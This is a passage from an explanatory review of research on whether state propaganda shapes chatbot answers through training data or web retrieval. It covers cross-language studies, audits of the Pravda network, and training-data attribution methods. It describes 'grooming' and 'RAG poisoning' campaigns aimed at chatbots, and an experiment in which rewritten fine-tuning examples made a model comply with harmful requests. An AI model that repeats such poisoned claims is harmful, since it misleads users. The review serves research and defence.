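One referee pointed out that earlier studies had found political differences between a model's answers in different languages, and thought the result unsurprising because models reflect their training data. Waight and colleagues replied that a model uses many of the same parameters for all its languages and that post-training changes those parameters for every language at once, so the effect of state media in one language could have disappeared. They also see their contribution as connecting the difference to a known body of text, which a comparison between languages cannot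 do by itself.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media produces this difference, the same difference should appear in other countries without a free press. Waight and colleagues looked for countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, because text in such a language comes mostly from one media system. They kept only those whose language GPT-4o could translate reliably. The 37 countries that remained include Vietnam, Turkmenistan, Türkiye, Poland, Japan and Denmark, but not China.

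Researchers put about 134 questions per country to four GPT and Claude models, asking each question in both the national language and English. The questions covered the country, its institutions and its politicians. Language models then judged which answer in each pair was more favorable. The lower a country's score on the World Press Freedom Index, the more often the answer in the national language was more favorable. In the countries with the freest media, those answers were about as favorable as the English ones, or somewhat less so.

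The researchers tried several ways to make this correlation disappear:

- They asked about the United States and China in each language instead of the home country. In general, the link with press freedom disappeared, as it should if the effect concerns a country's own media. However, the languages of less free countries did produce somewhat more favorable answers about China.
- They replaced English with Spanish and then with Chinese as the language of comparison. The pattern remained, except for Claude 3 Sonnet when the comparison was with Chinese.
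- They had GPT-4o judge the Claude models' answers in place of Claude 3 Opus, with very similar results. The pattern was weaker for the Claude models when the judge read both answers in the national language.
- They used other measures of press freedom and censorship, which gave similar results. The weakest link was with a government's technical capacity to censor, which is a poor guide to how free a country's media are.

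Differences were much smaller for questions about politicians than for questions about countries and institutions, especially with the Claude models. Waight and colleagues attribute this to Claude's reluctance to discuss political figures. The differences may also be smaller because the list included opposition leaders, whom state media would be unlikely to praise.

The study does not include a search for state text in any of the 37 languages. The state media articles collected in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* could help researchers fill this gap. Until they do, the link between training data and answers is much better supported for China than for Vietnam or Turkmenistan.

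### Patriotism, post-training and other explanations

People may write more warmly about their own country in their own language. The training experiment suggests this accounts for some of the difference between Chinese and English answers, because even web text without detectable state wording made Llama's answers about China more favorable. No study shows how much of the difference in GPT or Claude comes from such text.

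The comparison of 37 countries is the best evidence that patriotism is not the whole explanation. If patriotism explained everything, answers about Denmark would be more favorable in Danish, and answers about Estonia in Estonian, just as answers about Vietnam are in Vietnamese. The same argument applies to the possibility that a chatbot flatters the nationality the user's language suggests. Waight and colleagues note that competition between news outlets in free countries can create demand for negative news.

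However, press freedom affects more than the number of scripted articles. Governments also delete criticism, and people who fear punishment do not write it. Both could make the remaining text more favorable to the government without adding propaganda. Waight and colleagues consider censorship part of the same system of control, which is reasonable when the question is whether governments influence models, but an investigator cannot trace an answer to articles that nobody published.

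Post-training is harder to rule out. Developers may train their models to be critical of authoritarian governments, and this training may work better in English than in other languages. An English answer would then be more critical than a Chinese one even if both languages' training data had the same slant. In the Llama experiment, Waight and colleagues translated the post-training examples into Chinese and repeated the test. The scripted news then had a smaller effect, so the language of post-training matters.

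Replacing English with Spanish as the comparison language in the 37-country study does not show how thoroughly each developer post-trained its model in each language. If weak post-training in small languages were the only cause, Estonian should show the same effect as Turkmen. But Estonia is in the group of countries with the freest media, where answers in the national language were no more favorable than answers in English. Only the developers could settle the question, by testing their models before and after post-training.

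Models from different developers can differ widely in how favorably they describe China. When GPT-4o compared its own answers about China with those of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, it judged DeepSeek-R1's more favorable on 99% of the questions, across Chinese and English combined. The comparison does not show whether this comes from DeepSeek's training data or from deliberate tuning.

A smaller study of vaccination schedules avoids the problem of judging what is favorable. Waight and colleagues asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, at what age children should receive each dose of a vaccine. Every model gave the American schedule most often. Where a country's schedule differed from the American one, a model was more likely to give the age on that country's schedule if most speakers of the language lived there. For GPT-4o, the estimated chance rose from about 8% for a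 country with 60% of a language's speakers to nearly 17% for one with 98%. A health ministry can apparently influence answers in its own language too, without any propaganda, but even at its highest this influence was weak compared with that of the American schedule.

### Newer models

Waight and colleagues repeated the training experiment with another version of Llama, Llama 3.1 8B. Training on scripted news again made the model's answers about China more favorable, and it also affected answers in other languages.

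The GPT and Claude figures in the article come from models released in 2024 or earlier. For publication, Waight and colleagues replicated the completion test, the comparison of Chinese with English, and the 37-country study on the newest models then available. These results are on the project's companion site.

A future model could give the same answers in every language and still reflect state influence. Waight and colleagues point out that a developer could translate each question into another language before the model answers it, or use extensive extra training to make the answers agree. State media would still be in the training data, but comparing answers across languages could no longer detect its influence.

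### Why the method cannot trace an answer to an article

All these results are rates across many answers. Suppose a chatbot tells a user, in Chinese, that the National People's Congress represents the people. The studies are evidence that state media contributed to such answers in general, but this particular answer might have been the same without state media in the training data. Even when GPT-3.5 answered questions about China, the raters preferred the English-prompted answer about a quarter of the time.

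The training experiment cannot trace influence to a single article either, because the researchers measured the model only after every 6,400 examples. They could have measured more often, but a change that is clear after thousands of articles may be too small to detect after one. Many scripted articles also repeat the same phrases, so if one article were missing, the model could learn its phrases from the others.

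The method works best for sources that resemble Chinese state media. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence if it produces a lot of text on a subject, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is mostly confined to one country and rare in training data. The Pravda network also publishes a lot, but in dozens of languages, including English and French, in which many other publishers cover the same events. Comparing languages would therefore be a poor way to detect its influence. An investigator could instead train one copy of an open-weight model on Pravda articles and another on matched news from other sources. A difference between the two would show that the articles can change a model's answers, but the investigator would need other evidence that a commercial chatbot was trained on them.

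## The view that chatbots mostly fetch propaganda rather than learn it

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a chatbot may cite a Pravda article it never trained on, and a page can reach users within hours of publication. On this view, most of the propaganda in chatbots' answers comes from retrieval, and investigators should examine what the search returned before they look at the training data. The evidence comes mainly from audits, in which researchers put questions to chatbots and count how many answers repeat false claims or cite state media.

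### The dispute over grooming

The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (February 2025) that the Pravda network "appears to be set up to flood" language models with pro-Kremlin content. The nonprofit based this on the network's huge output and tiny audience.

Eight days later, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit that seemed to confirm the warning. *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) tested ten chatbots with questions about 15 false claims that the network had spread, and 33% of the answers repeated the false claim. One question was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Zelensky had not banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, which was never available in Ukraine, but six of the ten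 chatbots repeated the claim as fact. One of the six cited three Pravda articles.

NewsGuard accused the network of infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots and warned that the network's many articles could also saturate their training data. Its audit did not test whether any particular answer came from retrieval or training.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (October 2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported much lower figures. Of the answers they collected, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. They found little evidence of grooming and attributed the citations mainly to data voids.

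| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Ten | Four: ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 |
| Prompts | 45: each of 15 claims in a neutral, a leading and a malicious version | 13: five from NewsGuard, five on details found only in Pravda stories, three on widely debunked claims |
| Answers | 450 | 416, from four runs of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern |
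| What counts as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat urging caution | Confirming it |
| Answers that repeat a claim | 151 (33.6%) | 21 (5.0%) |
| Answers that link to a Pravda site | 56 (12.4%) | 34 (8.2%) |

The two audits' results differ much less on links to Pravda sites than on repeated claims, so much of the gap probably comes from differences in prompt wording and scoring. NewsGuard's leading prompts assumed that the claim was true and asked for more details, and its malicious prompts were designed to make the chatbot produce misinformation. According to flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a blog post critical of such audits, NewsGuard confirmed to Swiss reporters that a chatbot failed if it merely agreed with the falsehood in the question. NewsGuard declined to release its full list of prompts.

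NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim and only advised caution. Alyukov and colleagues would not have counted such an answer as support. NewsGuard does not report how many of the 151 answers contained a caveat, or how each chatbot performed, so readers cannot recalculate its result under the stricter rule or for only the four chatbots that both audits tested.

Timing may have mattered too. Alyukov and colleagues collected their answers on 22 April 2025, almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report. By then, a chatbot searching for one of these claims could have found NewsGuard's explanation of why it was false, and developers had good reason to block the Pravda sites.

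The second audit also provides less evidence than 416 independent answers would. Three of the four chatbots almost always gave the same kind of answer when given the same prompt again, so the result depends heavily on the choice of 13 prompts. Each prompt accounts for 32 answers, so replacing one could change the overall rate by as much as 7.7 percentage points, which is more than the rate itself.

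### What data voids can explain

The case for data voids rests on which prompts led to Pravda links. Of the 34 answers with such links, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from the prompts about details found only in Pravda stories. None of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims linked to the network. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would have produced Pravda links for many kinds of prompts, not just obscure ones.

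This is good evidence about search, but a link shows only what the chatbot retrieved. A model that had learned a false claim in training could repeat it without citing anything. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used a Pravda link to do so. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21, while nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Data voids explain Copilot's links well, but Gemini may have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training, or accepted the question's premise.

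Data voids and grooming are also compatible. A network that republishes almost everything from pro-Kremlin channels, in dozens of languages, will often have the only page on an obscure subject, whether or not it planned to. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a data void on purpose, but they would expect a network with that aim to concentrate on niche subjects. Crovitz, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, has made the data void argument himself in *'Data Voids' Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*.

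The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested chatbots only on data voids, using questions about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. It collected 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%. These rates do not contradict the 5% in the earlier audit, because GDI chose subjects on which a search would find little else. The rates also include answers that repeated a claim and then questioned it. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%.

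### State media on well-documented subjects

The largest audit, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), points to a problem that data voids do not explain. The study, for NATO's centre for strategic communications in Riga, analysed 18,263 answers to questions about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search tool and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results. In Russian, 34.6% of the answers cited sources that a hostile state owns or influences, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian.

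The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these citations. Most led to openly Russian state media and institutions, and the citations appeared most often on well-documented subjects. The search tools often selected state media over reliable pages, especially in Russian. The rate for Russian answers about the 2026 Swedish election was 20.9%, so the pattern extends beyond Latvia, though Latvia's Russian-language media seem to strengthen it.

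Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found no increase in citations of Russian state media before the Latvian election, and take this as a sign that the differences come mainly from how the assistants retrieve pages. The lack of an increase is good evidence against a campaign timed for the election, but it doesn't rule out a network that publishes at the same rate all year. The answers were also generally factual, so a citation did not usually mean that the chatbot had repeated a false claim.

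*Talking points*, an earlier audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), also found few links to the Pravda network. It tested four chatbots with 300 queries about the war in Ukraine in five languages, not including Russian. Almost 18% of the answers cited Russian state-attributed sources, but only two links led to Pravda sites. Such sources were cited in 11% of answers to neutral queries and 24% of answers to queries that demanded support for a pro-Russian opinion. The audits that found many more Pravda links started from claims that the network was known to spread.

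Paywalls may be one reason search tools return state media. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a study by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, cites a survey in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their articles. State media are usually free to read. A subject that journalists cover well can therefore still be close to a data void for a chatbot.

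FDD's audit found state-aligned media in 57% of answers about three international conflicts. The figure is high partly because FDD counts Al Jazeera, which the Qatari government largely funds, and Turkish and Chinese outlets as well as Russian ones. Every prompt also ended with "Cite your sources", so the rate may be lower in ordinary conversations. Some of the results show that a chatbot's sources can differ widely from those of an ordinary search. When asked for the latest casualty figures in Ukraine, Claude cited a Pravda site, but FDD found no Pravda page in the first 100 Google results for the same question.

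State media articles that a chatbot retrieves can influence its answer as well as be cited in it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* describes an experiment that asked models about territorial disputes and supplied them with articles from different countries' state media. The answers moved towards the claims of the country whose articles the model had received, and English-language articles aimed at foreign readers had the strongest effect. Because the researchers controlled which articles each model received, the experiment is better evidence that retrieved articles influence answers than a count of citations.

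### What Russian operators intend

Leaked documents show that at least one Russian organisation wants to influence what chatbots find. In June 2026, Bloomberg News reported on 73 files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under American, British and EU sanctions. beSpacific's *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality*, which reproduces the opening of the story, describes plans for a large network of Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks, meant to shape how people and AI chatbots understand political issues.

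These files are better evidence of intent than the Pravda network's publishing habits, but they concern a different organisation. They include project proposals, in which a contractor has good reason to exaggerate what its projects can achieve. The files do not show that any chatbot's answers changed.

*GEO for Geopolitics* (Miller, Perry and Devine, 2026), a British study for the think tank Demos, tried to connect such efforts with their effects. It examined "RAG poisoning", the manipulation of web pages so that chatbots will retrieve and repeat them. According to *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026), the researchers took 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, then questioned five models in English, German and French. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded this supposed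 human rights group, which is under EU and US sanctions.

Miller reports in *AI Manipulation* that there were 3,000 answers. Of these, 16.6% endorsed the foundation's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and about 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. OpenAI replied that the researchers had used a developer-only model that has since been retired.

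The critic at flyingpenguin objects that the test cannot distinguish claims a model retrieved from claims it learned in training. This objection applies to most of these audits, since they record what a chatbot answered and cited but do not check what it would have answered without searching. The critic also disputes the evidence that the foundation had designed its site to attract AI systems. One supposed sign was a setting that lets search engines show excerpts of any length, but a common WordPress plugin adds this setting automatically, and it also appears on Demos's own page about the report.

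### How to tell retrieval from learning

The most direct check is to ask the same model the same question with search turned off. If the false claim disappears, it probably came from retrieval; if it remains, the model may have learned it. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* describes a 2026 benchmark that tests models in English, Estonian and Russian without web search or other tools. The benchmark was developed with experts from Propastop, an Estonian group that monitors propaganda, and includes neutral questions, questions with false assumptions, and requests for misinformation.

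A model may also repeat a claim with search off only because the question suggested it. An investigator can control for this by adding questions about false stories that nobody has published. If the model agrees with those just as often, its agreement with the Pravda story is not evidence of learning. Conversely, a model may have learned a claim but be too uncertain to state it until a search finds a supporting page, so the claim would seem to come entirely from retrieval. Many public chatbots also determine automatically when to search. The developer version usually gives more control, but it may answer differently from the public product.

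A second check is to ask about claims that first appeared after the model's training cutoff. On 20 October 2026, a fake video accused a Texas Senate candidate of misconduct. By 2 November, when the Council on Foreign Relations published *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, AI tools from Google and Microsoft had repeated the video's claims. Thirteen days is far too short for a developer to collect the claims, train a model on them and release it. GDI asked about a similarly recent claim. In July 2026, Russia's defence ministry said that Russian forces had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Mistral's eight answers ranged from "no evidence" to presenting the capture as a fact.

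This check is very reliable for the claim in question, but it can only detect retrieval. An audit of only new claims would make retrieval seem the only route, because the models have had no chance to learn them. The investigator must also confirm that a claim is new. Russian media have for years accused the United States of running biological laboratories in Ukraine, and a model could answer a question about the latest version from what it learned about earlier ones.

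Reading the cited pages can show whether they contain the claim. In one of NewsGuard's examples, the chatbot attributed its answer to "an article on Pravda EN dated February 20, 2025", which leaves little doubt that it had retrieved the page. In other cases, the answer does not match the citation. One ChatGPT answer to FDD gave the share of the Gaza Strip under Israeli control as "more than 50%", but two of the articles it cited gave figures of 70% and about 81%. The lower figure must have come from another page or from the model's training, and a reader could not tell which from these two citations.

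Even when a cited page matches a chatbot's answer perfectly, the answer may not have come from that page. Suppose that a chatbot learned in training that the Ardanian health minister had bought a vineyard. When a user asks about the minister, it searches, finds a page with the same story and cites it. The page supports the answer, but the chatbot would have given the same answer without it. Nor does a missing citation prove that the chatbot answered from its training. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so the researchers had to look for sources in the text of its answers.

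Investigators can also block the suspect sites and repeat the question. This is the retrieval version of training a model without a document, and it takes much less computation. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, but it suggests that a site can appear in the search results without being the reason for the answer. The same claim may have been available on sites not on the list.

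An investigator can rule out retrieval by running a completion test on a base model with no search tool, as DFRLab did. The result applies only to that model, and a chatbot built on a different one may have learned something else.

No single check settles every case. The most useful combination is probably a test with search turned off, including control questions, followed by a test with the suspect sites blocked. If the chatbot still repeats a claim in both tests, the investigator has good reason to look at the training data.

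### Pages that serve both routes

Even if retrieval explains most of chatbots' current citations of propaganda, the same pages can enter future training data through Common Crawl, which already holds tens of thousands of Pravda pages. A page that appears in search results because little else covers its subject may also be one of the few pages on that subject in a training corpus.

When publishers block AI crawlers, they affect both what chatbots fetch and what they learn. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* divides state and public media in English web crawls into outlets with editorial independence, such as the BBC, and outlets under state control. Controlled outlets' share of these pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The sharpest recent increase began in late 2024, when pages from independent outlets became several times rarer because publishers had opted out of crawling. A chatbot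 that draws on a broadcaster's account of an event, from its training data or the web, is therefore increasingly likely to use one from a controlled outlet. This does not mean that propaganda dominates the crawls, since state and public media together made up only 0.19% of all pages in 2025.

Propaganda on Wikipedia can also reach chatbots through both retrieval and training. Chatbots cited Wikipedia in response to 80% of FDD's questions, and developers commonly include it in training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia articles had cited Pravda sites as sources. A chatbot can retrieve or learn a claim that enters an article this way even if its developer blocks the Pravda domains, because the text comes from Wikipedia.

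Developers therefore have to keep propaganda out of training data and search results separately. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of a multilingual European model removed the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions from their training data. If someone connects that model to web search, it can still retrieve the same sites.

The view is most convincing for recent, specific claims, which a model often cannot have learned. It is much less convincing for slant, because the model that Waight and colleagues trained on Chinese state news gave more favorable answers about China without searching.

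Investigators could find out whether retrieved claims later become learned ones by asking each new model the same questions with search turned off. The supposed ban on Truth Social would be a good test, because it never happened and Pravda sites published several articles about it. If newer models began to describe the ban as real, but not control stories that nobody had published, that would be evidence of learning. By then, however, their training data would probably also contain NewsGuard's report, which quotes the false claim to debunk it.

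## Do text matches and influence scores find causes?

A search of the training data for the source of a chatbot's answer produces a list of documents, ranked by shared wording or by influence score. Researchers test these lists in two ways. A retrieval test checks whether the documents that state the claim rank first. A retraining test checks whether a model trained without the top documents changes as the method predicts. A method can pass one test and fail the other. For example, a word search for "Oren Vask" and "vineyard" would put articles about the Ardanian minister at the top, even if removing any one of them from the training data would leave the model's answer unchanged.

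### Scoring a method by retraining

Removing one document at a time would take a training run for each, so researchers usually remove many at once. The linear datamodeling score, which *TRAK* (2023) introduced, compares a method's predictions with the behavior of models trained on random subsets, often half the data each. For each subset, the prediction is the sum of the influence scores of the documents in it. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and what the retrained models do, averaged over many queries. A score of 1 means the method ranked the retrained models perfectly, and 0 means its ranking was no better than chance.

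In an invented example, a method gives four articles influence scores of 4 (A), 3 (B), 2 (C) and −1 (D). A and B tell the vaccine story in almost the same words.

| Articles kept | Sum of scores | Probability of the vineyard answer after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | 0.60 |
| A and C | 6 | 0.70 |
| B and D | 2 | 0.50 |
| C and D | 1 | 0.20 |

The method has the first two models in the wrong order, because B adds little once A is there. With m subsets, and d as the difference between a subset's two ranks, the correlation is

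1 − 6 × Σd² / (m × (m² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8

The tests in *dattri* (2024) use 50 models, each trained on a random half of the data. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) uses 100 subsets and trains several models on each, because runs on the same data differ in their starting weights and example order. These random differences lower the score of even a perfect method, and *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives a correction for them. Training five models on each of 100 subsets would take 500 runs. Nobody could afford hundreds of pretraining runs of a large language model, so most of the evidence comes from small models or from fine-tuning.

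The score also has two weaknesses for tracing propaganda. It uses only ranks, so a method that predicts a 1% change where the real change is 50% can still score 1. And it relies on random halves of the data, which almost never leave out a whole campaign. If 41 pages contain the vaccine story, the chance that a random half of a large corpus includes none of them is about one in two trillion.

### Models trained with and without the evidence

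In a November 2026 study, Sindlinger and colleagues picked a grammatical pattern or a set of facts and trained two GPT-2-type models, one on all the training sentences and one without the sentences that contained that pattern or those facts. For their main tests, they used only questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so they knew that the removed sentences, as a group, had made the difference. They then checked whether three influence methods (gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC) ranked those sentences at the top.

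In the larger models, removing the sentences lowered accuracy to chance or below on three of the four grammatical patterns. On words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, accuracy fell from 86% to 54%.

The researchers ranked each training sentence by its influence on a correct test sentence minus its influence on an incorrect version. The table shows how many of the top ten contained the right pattern or fact, using the best influence method in each case.

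| What the model had learned | Share of the top ten on target |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% |
| Facts, in a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, in a model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

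BM25, the word-search formula, got 100% for "himself" and equalled the best influence method for "Which girls ran?", but did worse on the others. The comparison on facts put BM25 at a disadvantage because the words shared by "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" cancel out, leaving only the countries. BM25 did much better when the researchers ranked sentences using the correct statement alone.

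Of these tests, the one on facts is the closest to tracing a false news story. Each fact links two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, and a sentence counted as on target only if it named both. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 19% of the top ten sentences named both, while 66% named only one. Many were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these to a step that adjusts for the size of each gradient, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. An investigator looking for the source of the vaccine story might similarly get mostly pages that mention only Vask or only vineyards.

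Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts by only 3.7 percentage points in one model and 3.2 in the other, but these net figures combine larger losses and gains. The Wikipedia model was right about roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training data supported. The model trained without the supporting sentences got 261 of those wrong, or about 40%, but got roughly 160 others right that the Wikipedia model had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing one answer can help a model with another question. For example, without "Warsaw" to choose from, a model may correctly name "Prague" as the Czech capital.

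The other 60% of the facts survived, even though the researchers had removed every sentence they could find that named both entities. They had also removed sentences naming just one, unless that entity was very common. Their search may have missed some alternative names, and a model can guess some facts from names and other associations.

Sindlinger and colleagues conclude that influence functions find relevant text, but much of it is only indirectly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, may help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". This is a reasonable defence, and 26% is far better than random selection from five million sentences would achieve. But the study does not show how much the indirect sentences contributed, because the researchers did not retrain the models without the top-ranked ones. They also used small models and only one training run for each condition.

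### When many pages carry the same claim

Methods that score documents one at a time can miss the combined effect of copies. Suppose each copy of the vaccine story halves the chance that the model fails to learn it. With ten copies, the model repeats the story with a probability of 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. With nine, the probability is 99.8%. Each copy therefore gets a score of about 0.1 percentage points, and the ten scores add up to about one point, but removing all ten copies would lower the probability by 99.9 points.

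Yu and colleagues measured how repetition affects rankings. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so it could have learned the answers only from their documents, and varied the number of differently worded documents that stated each fact. As the number rose from 1 to 50, the share of these documents that TRAK ranked at the top fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. For EK-FAC, it fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding documents that looked like the test question but were about something else reduced TRAK's share to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout because each invented fact contained distinctive words. It would have a similar advantage in tracing a laundered story that contains an unusual name, but not in tracing a slant.

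The usual answer to this problem is group attribution, which estimates the effect of removing a whole set of documents. The easiest method is to add up the individual scores, but Matlin and colleagues warn that the sum is not the group's effect, as the ten copies show. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) instead uses formulas that can represent how groups act together. In a test with twelve groups, the direct predictions of one such formula had a low rank correlation with the retraining results (0.164), and summing its individual scores gave an even lower one (0.031).

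The most reliable way to measure a group of documents' effect is to retrain the model without them. Testing one suspected campaign takes one additional training run, or several to average out random differences. With twelve groups that may interact, there are 4,096 possible combinations to test. If the investigator misses a few copies of a claim, those copies could keep it in the retrained model.

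### Influence scores against word search

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested TrackStar at a much larger scale. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, 160 billion tokens of cleaned web text, and searched all 365 million of its passages. For each of 5,415 facts, they compared TrackStar's ten highest-ranked passages with BM25's.

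One measure was the mean reciprocal rank. If the first passage that states the fact is in fourth place, the question scores ¼. A method that always puts such a passage first scores 1. The other measure was how much the probability of the correct answer rose when the researchers gave the finished model one more training step on a single passage.

| | BM25 | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reciprocal rank of the first passage stating the fact | 0.687 | 0.338 |
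| Facts with such a passage in the top ten | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Average rise in the answer's probability after one training step | 0.83% | 2.11% |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding text that states a fact, but much worse at finding text that moves the model towards it. Chang and colleagues argue that these are different properties of a text. When the model correctly answered that the runner Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, TrackStar's top passage was about an American professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. The passage does not mention the runner, but it could have helped the model link the name to Ethiopia and guess the city from that.

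This is a good reply to the criticism that influence methods often miss the page that states a fact, but it does not show that TrackStar found the passages that taught the model the fact. TrackStar's score is meant to estimate the effect of a little more training on a passage, which is very close to what the second test measures. Chang and colleagues chose that test because retraining the model without each passage would have taken too much computation. They also note that a model may learn a common fact early, after which passages stating it have only small gradients. Further training on an article that taught a model a false story could therefore have little effect on the finished model.

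Chang and colleagues also looked at 1,592 questions that the model got wrong. Only 7.1% of the top passages supported its incorrect answer, and many of those answers were acceptable alternatives. More often, the passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing. Investigators may therefore find that a chatbot did not learn its false claim from any page.

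Supporting documents often don't appear near the top of an influence ranking. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to rank a sample of 5 million pretraining documents for two models from the AI company Cohere. They asked each model 40 factual questions and found the answer in the top 500 documents for 55% of the questions with the 7-billion-parameter model and 30% with the 35-billion-parameter one. The larger model was asked more obscure questions, so the lower figure does not show that the method gets worse with size. Some of the answers were in Spanish or Portuguese documents, which a search for the English wording would probably have missed.

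The same two models relied on a different kind of document for mathematics. The answer to a calculation almost never appeared in the top 500 documents, but explanations of the method often did. A document that influenced the answer to one question about the slope of a line also tended to influence answers to others. A political slant might work similarly if many articles teach a model a way of describing a government instead of any particular answer. If so, the best evidence would be documents that influence many political answers, but Ruis and colleagues did not test this.

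### What happens when researchers delete the top documents

Some deletion tests support influence scores. Ruis and colleagues removed the highest-scoring examples from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model and trained it again. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of examples at random or by gradient similarity.

Results also depend on whether researchers target whole documents or smaller pieces of text. Matlin and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Coalson and colleagues, who used EK-FAC to trace toxic language in a small model. Dropping the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of them reduced it by 33% but noticeably damaged the model's general ability. Suppressing small clusters of tokens during training worked much better, reducing toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10, because toxic passages often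 sat inside otherwise ordinary documents.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared deleting fine-tuning examples with rewriting them. They mainly studied whether a model declines to answer questions that have no answer. In four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, they used EK-FAC to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Rewriting the answers while keeping the questions strongly changed the models' behaviour.

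They found the same contrast when they tested whether a 7-billion-parameter model refuses harmful requests. Before any change, the model scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a set of such requests on which higher scores mean a safer model. The table compares the examples predicted to most support refusal with randomly chosen examples.

| Change to the examples | Chosen by influence | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
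| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Given double weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten so that the answer complies | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the examples that the influence scores identified as important did slightly less damage than deleting random ones, but rewriting them did far more. Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores can find useful places to change what a model learns. That is useful to a developer, but an investigator wants to know what the existing text did. Deletion is the relevant test for that question, and the scores failed it in this experiment.

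Part of the failure may come from the approximations. Deng and colleagues tested methods that follow the training run by comparing their scores with the effect of leaving an example out of one training step. For a small Llama model at the highest learning rate they tried, the rank correlation was only 0.156, and their corrected formula for AdamW raised it to 0.276. At a learning rate one-twelfth as high, the correction raised it from 0.330 to 0.665. Errors also grew with the number of training steps that followed the example, so scores are likely to be least reliable for articles used early in a long pretraining run.

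Defenders of influence methods can point to several such improvements. K-FAC, which accounts for curvature, did better than plain gradient similarity in all of Sindlinger and colleagues' main comparisons. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's top passages stated the relevant fact more often as models grew and trained on more text. Yu and colleagues also tested their negative log-odds loss by removing the top documents and retraining. The resulting drop in factual accuracy rose from 8% to 40% with TRAK, and from 30% to 46% with EK-FAC when they also scored each document by its ten most influential tokens.

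These large gains make it unwise to dismiss the whole approach because of an older method's results. But the retraining tests with the clearest improvements used small models or fine-tuning. At larger scale, Chang and colleagues found better agreement with the facts in a document, which does not establish better predictions of what deletion would do.

### Different methods, different suspects

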